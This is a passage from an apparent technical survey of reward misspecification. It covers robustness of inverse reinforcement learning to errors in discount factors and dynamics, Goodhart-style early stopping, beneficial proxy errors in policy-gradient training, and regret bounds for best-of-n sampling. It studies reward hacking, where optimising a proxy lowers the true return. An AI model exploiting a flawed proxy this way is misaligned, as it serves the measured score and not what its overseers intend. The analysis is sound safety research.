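2. If f gives two rewards the same policy, those rewards are at most ε apart.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition matters most. The second requires the algorithm to succeed when its model is correct. Without it, a model that predicts the same policy for two very different rewards could still pass if the real person never produced that policy. The third ensures that the algorithm is never given behaviour its model rules out, such as random choices when the model allows only deterministic ones. The fourth only ensures that the model contains some error.

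The definition works with any distance between rewards, but it would be useless with EPIC, because all three behavioural models would fail the second condition for every ε below 1. Two rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution can have an EPIC distance of almost 1, and S'-redistribution does not affect any of the models.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an earlier, all-or-nothing version of the definition. It requires R̃ and R to be equivalent, meaning that they either rank all policies identically or have the same optimal policies. This version has two properties that can fail once errors up to ε are allowed. First, if two models can produce the same set of policies and one is robust to the other, then the second is also robust to the first. Second, a wrong model never gives a guarantee that the correct model could not. But the all-or-nothing version treats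 a tiny error in the reward the same as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate supposed at the time that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct reward, and left the question for later work.

### Errors that do no harm

Theorem 1 of *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* describes exactly which errors a model tolerates, provided it never gives the same policy to two rewards at a distance above zero. Boltzmann rationality and MCE both qualify, because potential shaping and S'-redistribution are the only changes to a reward that leave their policies the same. For such a model, f is ε-robust to g exactly when g differs from f and

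g(R) = f(t(R)),

where t is some transformation that moves no reward by more than ε. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward.

To prove one direction, suppose the person behaves this way. The algorithm then returns a reward at distance zero from t(R), and t(R) is within ε of R. For the other direction, suppose f is ε-robust to g. For each R, let t(R) be a reward that explains g(R) under f. By the first condition, t(R) is within ε of R.

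Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorem is hard to apply. To check whether a real person meets its conditions, we would have to compare the inferred reward with the true one, which is what we wanted to know.

In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate also work out how much t can change R. t can apply any amount of scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution, plus one change whose Euclidean size is at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times that of R's minimal-norm form, or about 20% for ε = 0.1. The limit in Proposition 3 of *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* is about half as large, and is sufficient but not necessary.

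The clearest positive result concerns the temperature β. If the algorithm assumes β = 1 but the person's β is 2, it infers a reward equivalent to 2R. This reward ranks every policy as R does, so its distance from R is zero. A wrong entropy weight α also only rescales the reward. Both results hold however large the error is, and even if the true β or α depends on the person's reward.

However, β must be the same in every state. Suppose someone in the two-room example takes the best action 90% of the time in both rooms. This corresponds to a β of 0.66 in the left room and 3.3 in the right. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 in both rooms infers that mistakes are equally bad in each. The reward it infers is 0.36 away from R and gives Left and Right the same return, although their true returns are 0 and 4.

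Swap is still the best policy under the inferred reward, as it is under the true one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds a reward with the correct optimal policies, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. If training reliably reaches the optimum, assuming Boltzmann rationality therefore tolerates a much wider range of human error.

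### A model that fails even when it is correct

The optimality model cannot meet the second condition for small ε, even if the person is optimal. Their behaviour reveals only which actions are best, and many reward functions share the same best actions but rank the other policies differently.

Skalse and Abate prove this by counting. A finite environment has finitely many combinations of optimal actions, but rewards can produce infinitely many policy orderings unless the environment has just one state and two actions. So there must be two rewards with the same optimal actions but different orderings, and the distance between them is some number E above zero. For any ε below E, the optimality model is not ε-robust to anything.

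In the two-room example, a perfectly optimal person with reward R always changes rooms. So would someone whose only reward was 1 for crossing from right to left. An algorithm that assumes the person is optimal could return either reward, and the two are 0.54 apart by the minimal-norm distance. An optimal person's behaviour still identifies the optimal policies, but the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, even under the all-or-nothing standard that requires only the correct optimal policies.

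Noise helps the other two models because it carries information about the reward. If a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes in the right room, the algorithm infers that the choices there differ less in reward.

### Small errors in the observed policy

Small differences between the predicted and observed policy are unavoidable, because the person may depart slightly from the model and the algorithm has to estimate their policy from limited observations. Ideally, a small difference in the policy would lead to only a small difference in the inferred reward.

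Skalse and Abate show when small modelling errors yield a reward close to the true one. Suppose a person's actual behaviour g never differs from the model f by more than δ, under some measure of distance between policies. Then f is ε-robust to all such errors if and only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart under f. If two distant rewards produced nearly the same policy, a person could swap the policies for those two rewards and otherwise behave as f predicts. This would be only a small departure from f, but the algorithm would infer each reward in place of the other.

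By Theorem 3, no continuous model passes this test for any ε below 1 and any δ above zero when the difference between policies is measured by Euclidean distance. Boltzmann rationality and MCE are both continuous. The counterexample uses a person whose rewards are so small that they act almost at random. If we divide R by 100 in the two-room example, a Boltzmann-rational person goes right from the left room 50.8% of the time. Under −R divided by 100, they do so 48.8% of the time. In the right room, they go left about 50.2% of the time under both. It would take several thousand observations to tell these two people apart reliably, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. Dividing by a larger number makes the policies as similar as we like.

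Continuity also explains why errors in β are harmless. A continuous model that ignored the scale of the reward would have to assign the same policy to every reward, because shrinking any reward towards zero would leave its policy unchanged. Any useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale. With such a model, a change in noise can be mistaken for a change in scale, which doesn't affect the ordering. This dependence on scale also makes people with opposite rewards behave alike when they care very little.

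Skalse and Abate show that excluding rewards below a minimum Euclidean size doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same large shaping term to two tiny opposite rewards makes both large without changing either person's behaviour.

We can instead set limits on the size of the canonical reward, which ignores shaping. A lower limit excludes people who are nearly indifferent. An upper limit excludes people so consistent that they almost never make mistakes, which carry most of the information. Within such limits, the Boltzmann model is continuous and never gives the same policy to two different canonical rewards. Since the permitted canonical rewards form a closed and bounded set, the policies of any two rewards at least ε apart differ by at least some fixed positive amount. Errors in the policy smaller than that amount are therefore tolerable, although the amount may be very small.

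### A discount rate of 0.98 instead of 0.99

Shaping has no effect on behaviour only if it uses the person's own discount factor. Suppose someone discounts at 0.99 and the algorithm assumes 0.98. Take any potential Φ and multiply the shaping term by 1,000. Then

1,000 · (0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) = 1,000 · (0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) + 10Φ(s′).

The left side has no effect on an agent that discounts at 0.99. On the right, the first term has no effect on an agent that discounts at 0.98, but the second gives that agent a real reward of 10Φ(s′) at every step. If ordinary rewards are around 1, this term far outweighs them.

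In the two-room example, let Φ be 1 in the right room and 0 in the left. The shaping term then gives a reward of 990 for entering the right room, −10 for each further step there, and −1,000 for leaving. Someone who discounts at 0.99 is exactly indifferent to these additions, so their behaviour does not reveal whether the term is part of their reward. For someone who discounts at 0.98, the term is equivalent to a bonus of 10 for every step that ends in the right room.

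The table shows returns at a discount factor of γ = 0.98, multiplied by 1 − γ so that they are averages per step. It leaves out a constant that is the same for every policy.

| Policy | R | R plus the loan | R minus the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 0.5 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| Right | 1.0 | 11.0 | −9.0 |
| Swap | 2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |

At 0.99, all three rewards rank the policies in the same order, with Swap best. At 0.98, adding the loan makes Right the best policy, and subtracting it makes Right the worst and Left the best. The distance between these two rewards is then 0.96, and a larger loan brings it closer to 1.

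Theorem 4 generalises this example. Suppose potential shaping with a model's own discount factor never changes the model's predictions. If that discount factor differs at all from the true one, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The environment only needs to have at least one state where actions affect where the agent goes. All three standard models meet the condition on shaping, and nearly any model with exponential discounting should too.

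The theorem holds whichever discount factor we use to measure the distance between rewards. If we use the algorithm's 0.98, the person's reward could be R plus the loan or R minus the loan. Both rewards produce the same behaviour, so the algorithm returns the same R̃, which can't be close to both. If we use the person's 0.99, the algorithm can add any multiple of a shaping term for 0.98 to R̃ without changing the fit, but at 0.99 that term changes how the reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate also prove that, whatever policy the algorithm observes, some of the rewards that explain it at one discount factor are almost exactly opposite at another.

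A distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, rather than the near-right angle that both papers describe, so the theorem as stated is somewhat weaker than it sounds. For Boltzmann rationality, however, the failure extends to every ε below 1. Some reward at a discount factor of 0.99 explains the policy that the loan alone would produce at 0.98. Subtracting an enormous loan from that reward doesn't change the person's behaviour, so the algorithm can return the loan as R̃ when the true reward is almost exactly its opposite.

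This matters for IRL because nobody knows the right discount factor γ precisely. Published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely, and reinforcement learning researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

### Slightly wrong dynamics

Theorem 5 gives the same result for errors about how the environment works. If S'-redistribution doesn't change a model's predictions, the model tolerates no error in the transition probabilities for any ε below 0.5. The term that gives 100 for a successful crossing and −400 for a failed one has the same effect as the loan, since it averages zero at one failure rate but not at another.

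Skalse and Abate give a more natural example on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. The person slips, so trying to move right takes them right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The algorithm assumes that they always move where they intend. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move with a rightward part, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Both treat leftward movement as the mirror image and give 0 for straight vertical moves. For someone who slips, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under either reward function, so both produce the same behaviour. Without slipping, trying to go right earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

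Designers can have the same problem even when their behavioural model is perfect. If they learn a reward in one environment and use it in another with different dynamics, none of the standard models guarantees that the reward has even the correct optimal policies there.

### Possible ways out

The negative theorems allow any reward as the person's true reward and as the algorithm's answer. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards to exclude the troublesome pairs. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm if the true reward gives reward on only a single transition. In that case, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Less drastic restrictions may not help. Making rewards depend only on the state and action, as many papers do, removes pure S'-redistribution, but averaged shaping terms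 still depend on the dynamics. The restricted set must also include the true reward, which the designer doesn't know.

A probabilistic guarantee avoids that last requirement. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards, such as simple ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, and the algorithm chooses from this set whenever it can. If the model is ε-robust on the set, then R̃ is within ε of R with probability at least 1 − δ. The difficulty is then to find a set that is both likely to contain the true reward and free of bad pairs.

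In the two-room example, choosing R̃ as the smallest reward that explains the person's behaviour does much better than the worst case. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person has the reward R and a discount factor of 0.99, while the algorithm assumes 0.98. The R̃ it returns is then less than 0.005 from R, whether we measure the distance using 0.98 or 0.99.

The same should hold for Boltzmann rationality in any finite environment. Given β, the observed policy determines how much worse each action is than the best one. The smallest reward with those gaps changes gradually as the assumed discount factor or dynamics change, so a small enough error in either leads to a small error in R̃, as long as we judge R̃ by the person's own discount factor and the real dynamics. By that standard, R and R plus the loan count as the same reward, so it doesn't matter which the person has.

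Skalse and Abate say that adding assumptions about how the algorithm chooses leaves most of their analysis unchanged. An algorithm that picks the smallest reward still fails their definition under the person's discount factor, but only because of the second condition, which covers people who behave exactly as the model assumes. For someone who really discounts at 0.99, that failure seems irrelevant. The theorems therefore show mainly that an algorithm is unsafe if it can return any reward that fits, and they are weaker evidence that every IRL method is fragile. Choosing the smallest reward doesn't make up for too little data, so the problem of people who are nearly indifferent remains.

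Skalse and Abate also suggest using a weaker distance. Replacing one STARC distance with another wouldn't help, because they are all equivalent up to constant factors. A weaker distance would have to give up part of the two-sided bound on regret, for example by requiring only that the optimal policies match. That requirement helps with people who make an unusual pattern of mistakes, such as the one who is right 90% of the time in both rooms. It doesn't help when the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong, since *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that these errors can change the optimal policies too. In the loan example, the best policy at 0.98 is Right for one reward and Left for the other.

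More accurate behavioural models should reduce errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models caused large errors but better models reduced them, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. Learning the model from data is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an algorithm that learns the reward and the behavioural model together by looking for the simplest combination always has degenerate solutions available.

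Better models may also need a different form of discounting. Behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, at a rate that is lower for rewards further in the future, while all three standard models assume exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic models are as sensitive to errors in their parameters as the standard models are.

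## Stopping optimisation early when the proxy is known to be close

A designer who can't get the proxy exactly right may still know roughly how wrong it is. Karwowski and colleagues ask how far an agent can safely optimise such a proxy. They assume only that the angle between R and R̃, projected as for the minimal-norm STARC distance, is at most θ, so the true reward could be any reward within that angle of the proxy.

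Karwowski and colleagues study Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, this typically means that the true return rises when the agent starts optimising the proxy and falls if it carries on too long. They explain this pattern by the shape of the set of policies and use the explanation to decide when to stop optimising.

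### Why the true return rises and then falls

An agent's policy corresponds to a point in the polytope of occupancy measures. Steepest ascent moves that point in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest. In the interior, this is the direction of the projected proxy, so the true return also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually the point reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. Since that probability can't fall further, the path turns and runs along the face, and moving in this new direction may lower the true return.

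For example, take the two rooms with the true reward R and a different proxy, which pays 4 for crossing from left to right and 2 for staying on the right. This proxy is 24 degrees from R. An agent that starts by choosing at random and follows steepest ascent takes this path:

| Point on the path | In left room, go right | In right room, go left | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
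| Start | 50% | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| First face | 100% | 40% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 5 | 4 |

On the first stretch, the agent learns to leave the left room, which raises both returns. Once it always leaves, the only choice left is what to do in the right room. Staying there gives a higher proxy return, while going back to cross again gives a higher true return. From then on, the proxy return rises by 0.5 and the true return falls by 0.5, which is 10% of the true return's range.

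In two dimensions, the true return falls after the turn if the proxy and the true reward point to opposite sides of a line at right angles to the face. In the example, the proxy is 12.6 degrees from this line and the true reward is 11.5 degrees from it on the other side. The original proxy R̃ is 18 degrees from R but leans the other way, so its path turns towards Swap and the true return keeps rising to 5. A drop is therefore less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, but it isn't certain when the angle is larger.

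The published example has two states and two proxies, one exactly halfway between the true reward and the other. Only the more distant proxy causes a drop. (The text of the paper has the two angles the wrong way round, as its reward tables show.)

Proposition 3 of the paper proves that the proxy return rises at the same rate or more slowly after each turn. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would be steeper than the direction the agent chose. The agent could have taken that line, because the polytope is convex, but it always takes the steepest direction available. More optimisation therefore brings more risk, because the path makes less progress in the proxy's direction as training goes on and drifts further sideways, where the true reward may differ.

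### A test for a single step

Theorem 1 gives a test for any move from a policy A to a policy B. The move lowers the true return for none of the rewards within θ of the proxy exactly when

(J̃(B) − J̃(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ ≥ sin θ · ‖r̃‖.

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in the occupancy measure, and ‖r̃‖ is the Euclidean norm of the projected proxy.

To see why, let α be the angle between the move and the projected proxy. The left side is then ‖r̃‖ · cos α. The least favourable true reward is a further θ away from the move, at an angle of α + θ. The move lowers the return under that reward if α + θ is more than 90 degrees, that is, if cos α < sin θ.

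In the example, ‖r̃‖ is 2.45 and sin θ is 0.41, so a move must gain at least 1.0 in proxy return per unit of distance. The first stretch gains 1.5 over a distance of 0.61, a rate of 2.45, and passes. It would pass for any θ up to 90 degrees, because it runs in the proxy's direction. The second stretch gains 0.5 over a distance of 0.94, a rate of 0.53, and fails. An agent that stops before the second stretch ends with a true return of 4.5 instead of 4.

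This is the stopping rule in Corollary 1. The agent optimises the proxy as usual, checks each step, and stops before the first one that fails. Under steepest ascent the rate never goes back up, so every later step would fail as well. With other algorithms the rule may stop too soon, but the true return still can't fall before it does. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed, so that training would continue only while steps fail the test.)

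According to the corollary, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true return of any point on the path. This holds in the two-room example but not always in higher dimensions, because among the possible true rewards, the return that falls first may already have risen more than the others. Suppose a single state has four actions with proxy rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and −1, the agent starts by choosing at random, and θ is 15 degrees. The rule stops when the agent takes the best action 56% of the time and the second best 44%. Shifting another three percentage points to the best action would slightly raise the worst-case return. The safety guarantee does not depend on the stopping point having the highest worst-case return, so it still holds.

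### Optimising the worst case directly

A designer can also look beyond a single path and choose the policy with the best worst case overall. Proposition 4 turns this into an ordinary optimisation problem. Suppose every possible true reward has the same projected size as the proxy, and describe each policy by its displacement from a fixed reference point. Let x be the part of the displacement in the proxy's direction and y the length of the part at right angles to it. The lowest return under any reward within θ is then proportional to

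x − tan θ · y.

The proxy return counts only x. The second term penalises moving sideways, and this penalty grows with the designer's uncertainty and disappears at θ = 0. Because the worst case is a minimum of linear functions, any policy that nearby changes can't improve is the best one overall.

In the two-room example, with the random policy as the reference point, this objective picks the same policy as the stopping rule. That policy gains at least 1.37 over the random policy for every true reward that is within 24 degrees of the proxy and has the same size. Continuing to the end of the path guarantees a gain of only 0.91.

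The occupancy measure is hard to compute in large environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against a worst-case reward, and it estimates occupancies with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a reference policy's.

### What stopping costs

Stopping early gives up some proxy return, and often some true return too. Just past the stopping point, return would fall under at least one possible true reward function but still rise under most of them, possibly including the actual one.

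Proposition 5 is meant to limit this loss. For rewards of size 1, the stopped policy falls short of the best possible true return by at most

diameter − d · cos θ,

where the diameter is the largest distance between any two occupancy measures and d is the distance from the start to the stopping point. The diameter limits how much true return there is to gain, and d · cos θ is meant to measure how much the agent has gained already. The published proof is only a sketch, and the second part is certain only until the path first turns. The bound is also loose. In the two-room example it allows a loss of 4.5, out of a range of 5, when the actual shortfall is 0.5.

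The experiments give a better idea of how much is lost by stopping early. In them, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,400 results. The environments were grids, trees and random ones with up to 512 states, with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99, and each true reward had ten proxies at increasing distances from it. Exact steepest ascent takes too much computation, so Karwowski and colleagues approximated it with Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy policies, making each policy gradually less random.

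With θ calculated from the known true reward, early stopping removed every drop in true return, but it also achieved much less true return than optimising the proxy fully. The losses were nearly the same for the maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann policies.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
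| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

Results varied widely around the averages. In some runs on the grid with a safe path, stopping early gained about 60%, and in others it lost everything. About four in five runs had no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce their true return. Even for runs with a drop, the paper's fitted line implies that stopping early increases true return only if the drop exceeds about 21% of the range, although the line fits the data loosely.

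The losses were smaller when θ was small. In a separate test on random environments, more distant proxies also caused drops that were larger and came earlier in training, but the correlation between angle and drop size was only 0.29. The number of states made no significant difference. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a drop matters more than good average performance, which seems right given these numbers.

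### Where θ comes from

The stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and a true reward that nobody can write down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that if an algorithm learned the proxy, the designer may be able to derive a limit from the algorithm and the amount of data. If experts can evaluate the true reward at some expense, the designer can estimate the angle directly. Both approaches are difficult. Skalse and Abate's results rule out a general limit for inverse reinforcement learning with a slightly wrong discount factor, and the sampling method that Skalse and colleagues tried on the simulated robot arm estimated an angle of 53 degrees between a perfect proxy and the true reward.

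Setting θ too high only reduces performance. For the original R̃, a designer who assumed 30 degrees rather than 18 would stop at a true return of 4.75 instead of 5. Setting θ too low can remove the protection altogether. For the new proxy, a designer who assumed 10 degrees would accept the second stretch and end at 4, the same return as with no stopping rule. The theorem gives no partial guarantee if θ is slightly too small.

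A designer can also use the stopping point to decide when to gather more information. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that stops training, obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller θ, and then continues. They prove that it reaches the best policy for the true reward if the proxies become arbitrarily accurate. In the two-room example, the agent would stop once it had learned to leave the left room, and the designer would then need to find out only whether it should stay in the right room or go back. The designer avoids spending effort on questions that don't affect training, but the procedure assumes that someone can always supply a better proxy and a correct limit on its error.

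A reader of Karwowski and colleagues' post summarising the paper objects that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. In a well-known story, the British offered a reward for dead snakes to reduce the number of snakes, and people began to farm them. The number of dead snakes may have been a good proxy until then, but it wasn't even approximately right for snake farms. The theorem covers this case, because the angle θ depends on the proxy's errors everywhere, including in behaviour that nobody has tried yet. But an official who estimated θ before anyone thought of snake farms would have set it far too low. The mathematics is sound, but θ is hard to estimate.

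A limit on the proxy's error that depends on distance from a starting policy has the same problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses such a limit and notes that estimating or validating it for a real evaluator is a separate empirical problem.

### Finding the stopping point from data

Another reader points out that training a language model is probably very unlike steepest ascent through occupancy measures. For language models, it may be more practical to measure where the true return peaks than to derive a safe stopping point from the angle between the proxy and true reward functions.

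Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply early stopping to best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. They define the hacking threshold as the value of n beyond which the true reward falls, and estimate it from a sample of responses that have both proxy and true scores. The estimate doesn't require knowing θ, but someone has to score the sample by the true reward.

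Their method relies on a theorem that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. The published theorem covers any bounded true reward, but it needs the further condition that the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose a response is good only if its proxy score is in the top 0.01%, or in the top 10% but outside the top 1%. The chance of returning a good response is then about 71% at n = 25, 10% at n = 1,000 and nearly 100% at n = 100,000. Someone who measured only small values of n would find the first peak but miss the later rise.

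*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about limiting an agent's capabilities. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes catastrophe. Yet under certain conditions, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' law. It shows that a suitable limit exists, but a designer would still have to find it.

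### Errors that speed up training

The angle treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they come up in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) instead sort errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. They find that some errors are harmless and others make the true reward rise faster.

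Their theory uses a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers. The model has a raw score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. If answers don't share features, training changes an answer's score at the rate

(probability of the answer) × (its proxy reward − the average proxy reward).

An answer's score therefore rises quickly only if the answer is already likely and its reward is above average. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. The model starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30%, so its average true reward is −0.44. If it trains on the true reward, the mediocre answer's score at first rises 26 times as fast as the best answer's. The model can then get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time, because learning nearly stops once one answer has almost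 all the probability.

Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1. Only the best answer then has an above-average reward, so the model moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer starts out rare enough, but the proven relative saving grows very slowly. If p is the initial probability of the best answer, the slow route takes a time of at least order p^(−14/13) and the fast one at most order 1/p, so the proven ratio between them grows only as p^(−1/13) as p shrinks.

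This proxy is very poor by the earlier criteria. With just three answers, it is 55 degrees from the true reward. Its worst-case regret is 90%, because it gives the mediocre answer and a bad one the same reward. But the policy-gradient path from this starting point leads to the best answer, so that disagreement does not matter here.

| Error in the proxy | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| High reward for a bad answer | Harmful: the model may learn to give it |
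| Middling reward for a bad answer that is likelier than the best one | Harmful: the model may get stuck on it |
| Wrong reward that is still below the starting average | Usually harmless, unless the answer is the best one |
| Wrong reward for a very unlikely answer | Harmless if training is short enough |
| Low reward for a mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one | Can speed up training |

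The guarantee for unlikely answers applies only if their initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so it gives little assurance about a rare but highly rewarded mistake when training is long. Also, if the best and mediocre answers share features, learning one can help with the other, and the error may bring no benefit.

Shang and colleagues then used the theory to evaluate 13 reward models with four small language models. The usual measure is how often a reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected ones. Their version doesn't count a mistake if the rejected responses all score below the language model's own average, since training won't favour them. It usually predicted the results of training better than the standard measure, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The tests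 used a separate reward model as the true reward.

In a second experiment, Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training a small model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When the model was much more likely to follow one instruction at the start of training, giving half the reward for each sometimes led it to learn only that easier one. Rewarding only fully correct responses could then teach it both. When the two instructions were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work well. In some cases partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so the initial probabilities don't fully determine which proxy works better.

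## Regret bounds for learned and repaired reward models

Developers of language models rarely know the angle between R and R̃, but they usually know how wrong the proxy was on a sample of answers. They draw the answers from a base policy, typically the language model before further training, have experts judge them, and compare the judgements with the proxy's scores. A common summary of the errors is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average of (R̃ − R)² over the base policy's answers.

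A low RMSE alone doesn't limit regret, because optimising the proxy changes which answers the model gives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical theory, lists finding out when such optimisation stays safe as one of the field's most important open problems. Most results so far combine the average error with a measure of how far optimisation moves the model.

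### Average error and coverage

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base policy gives answer y, and π(y) the probability under some other policy. The coverage coefficient of π is

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y).

C(π) is the average, over answers drawn from π, of how many times more likely π is to give that answer than the base policy is. It equals 1 if the two policies are the same, and a low value means good coverage. If π always gives the same answer, C(π) is 1 divided by the base policy's probability of that answer, so it is 100 for an answer with a base probability of 1%. C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the policies.

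Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a simple bound:

|J̃(π) − J(π)| ≤ √C(π) · RMSE.

The left side is the absolute value of the average error under π. That average equals the average under the base policy of the error times π(y)/π₀(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its absolute value is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares, which are the RMSE and √C(π).

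To bound regret, compare a good policy π\* with the policy π̂ that maximises the proxy return. Since π̂ scores at least as well under the proxy, it can lose true return only if the proxy underrates π\* or overrates π̂. Therefore

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ (√C(π\*) + √C(π̂)) · RMSE.

The first term is small if the base policy fairly often does what a good policy would do. The second is harder to control, because optimisation may choose a π̂ whose behaviour the data hardly include. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines separate coefficients for covering one optimal policy and for covering every policy that a candidate reward model could favour. The latter coefficient can be far larger.

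Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt. It gives the usual one 9,999 times in 10,000, and the proxy correctly scores that answer at its true reward of 0.5. The other answer is useless, with a true reward of 0, but the proxy scores it at 1. The RMSE is only 0.01, and an expert who checks 1,000 of the model's answers has a 90% chance of never seeing the useless one. Yet a policy that maximises the proxy gives the useless answer every time, and the true return falls from 0.5 to 0. This is consistent with the bound. The policy has a coverage coefficient of 10,000, so the proxy can overestimate its return by at most √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which equals the actual overestimate.

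RMSE can also make a proxy look worse than it is. A proxy that scores every answer to a prompt 0.3 too high has an RMSE of 0.3 on that prompt but ranks the answers perfectly. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract each prompt's average from both rewards before comparing them. They also show that fitting differences between answers to the same prompt removes this kind of error during training, although in linear models it can make the estimates noisier.

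### Why best-of-n gets worse

Best-of-n can select an answer y only if y is among the n samples, which happens with probability at most n · π₀(y). It therefore makes no answer more than n times as likely, so its coverage coefficient is at most n and the proxy overestimates its return by at most √n · RMSE.

Adding an excellent answer to the example shows both the benefit and the harm. The base policy gives this answer 1% of the time, and both rewards score it 0.9. The RMSE is still 0.01.

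| n | Excellent answer | Useless answer | Proxy return | True return | Limit on the overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 94% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.16 |

The true return peaks near n = 380, but the proxy return keeps rising, so nothing in the proxy scores marks the peak.

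Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, use the result that best-of-n's regret can grow with n. The underlying theorems come from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and n is large enough, best-of-n's regret against a policy π\* is at most a constant times

R_max · C(π\*) · log(R_max/RMSE) / n + √n · RMSE.

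The first term accounts for the risk that none of the n samples is as good as π\*'s answers, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term is the overestimate.

Huang and colleagues also prove that worst-case regret does grow with n. For each n, they construct a proxy whose regret is at least of order √n · RMSE, up to logarithmic factors. The two-answer example suggests how this happens. Suppose the proxy's only error is on an answer with probability 1/n. That error can be as large as √n · RMSE, and if it makes the answer score highest, best-of-n returns that answer about 63% of the time. The worst proxy is different for each n, which is why the useless answer in the table does little harm at n = 100.

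Huang and colleagues prove that any selection rule that uses only the base policy's samples, their probabilities and their proxy scores has a regret of at least ¼ · √C(π\*) · RMSE for some pair of true and proxy rewards. Best-of-n can do worse than this bound. Even with the best choice of n, its worst-case regret shrinks only as RMSE to the power ⅔, so reducing the RMSE by a factor of 1,000 reduces the worst-case regret by a factor of 100. Best-of-n is nearly optimal if π\* makes no single answer much more likely than the base policy does, which is a stricter condition than requiring the ratio of the two probabilities to be low on average.

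### Pessimistic and randomised choice

Best-of-n uses one number to control both how many answers the model considers and how strongly the proxy decides between them. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their rule follows the principle of pessimism, which means distrusting high estimates where data are scarce. It aims to give each answer the probability

π₀(y) · max{(R̃(y) − t)/λ, 0},

where λ is a number the designer sets and t makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the policy that maximises the proxy return minus λ/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Since the multiplier on π₀(y) never exceeds about R_max/λ, a very rare answer stays rare no matter how many samples the model draws.

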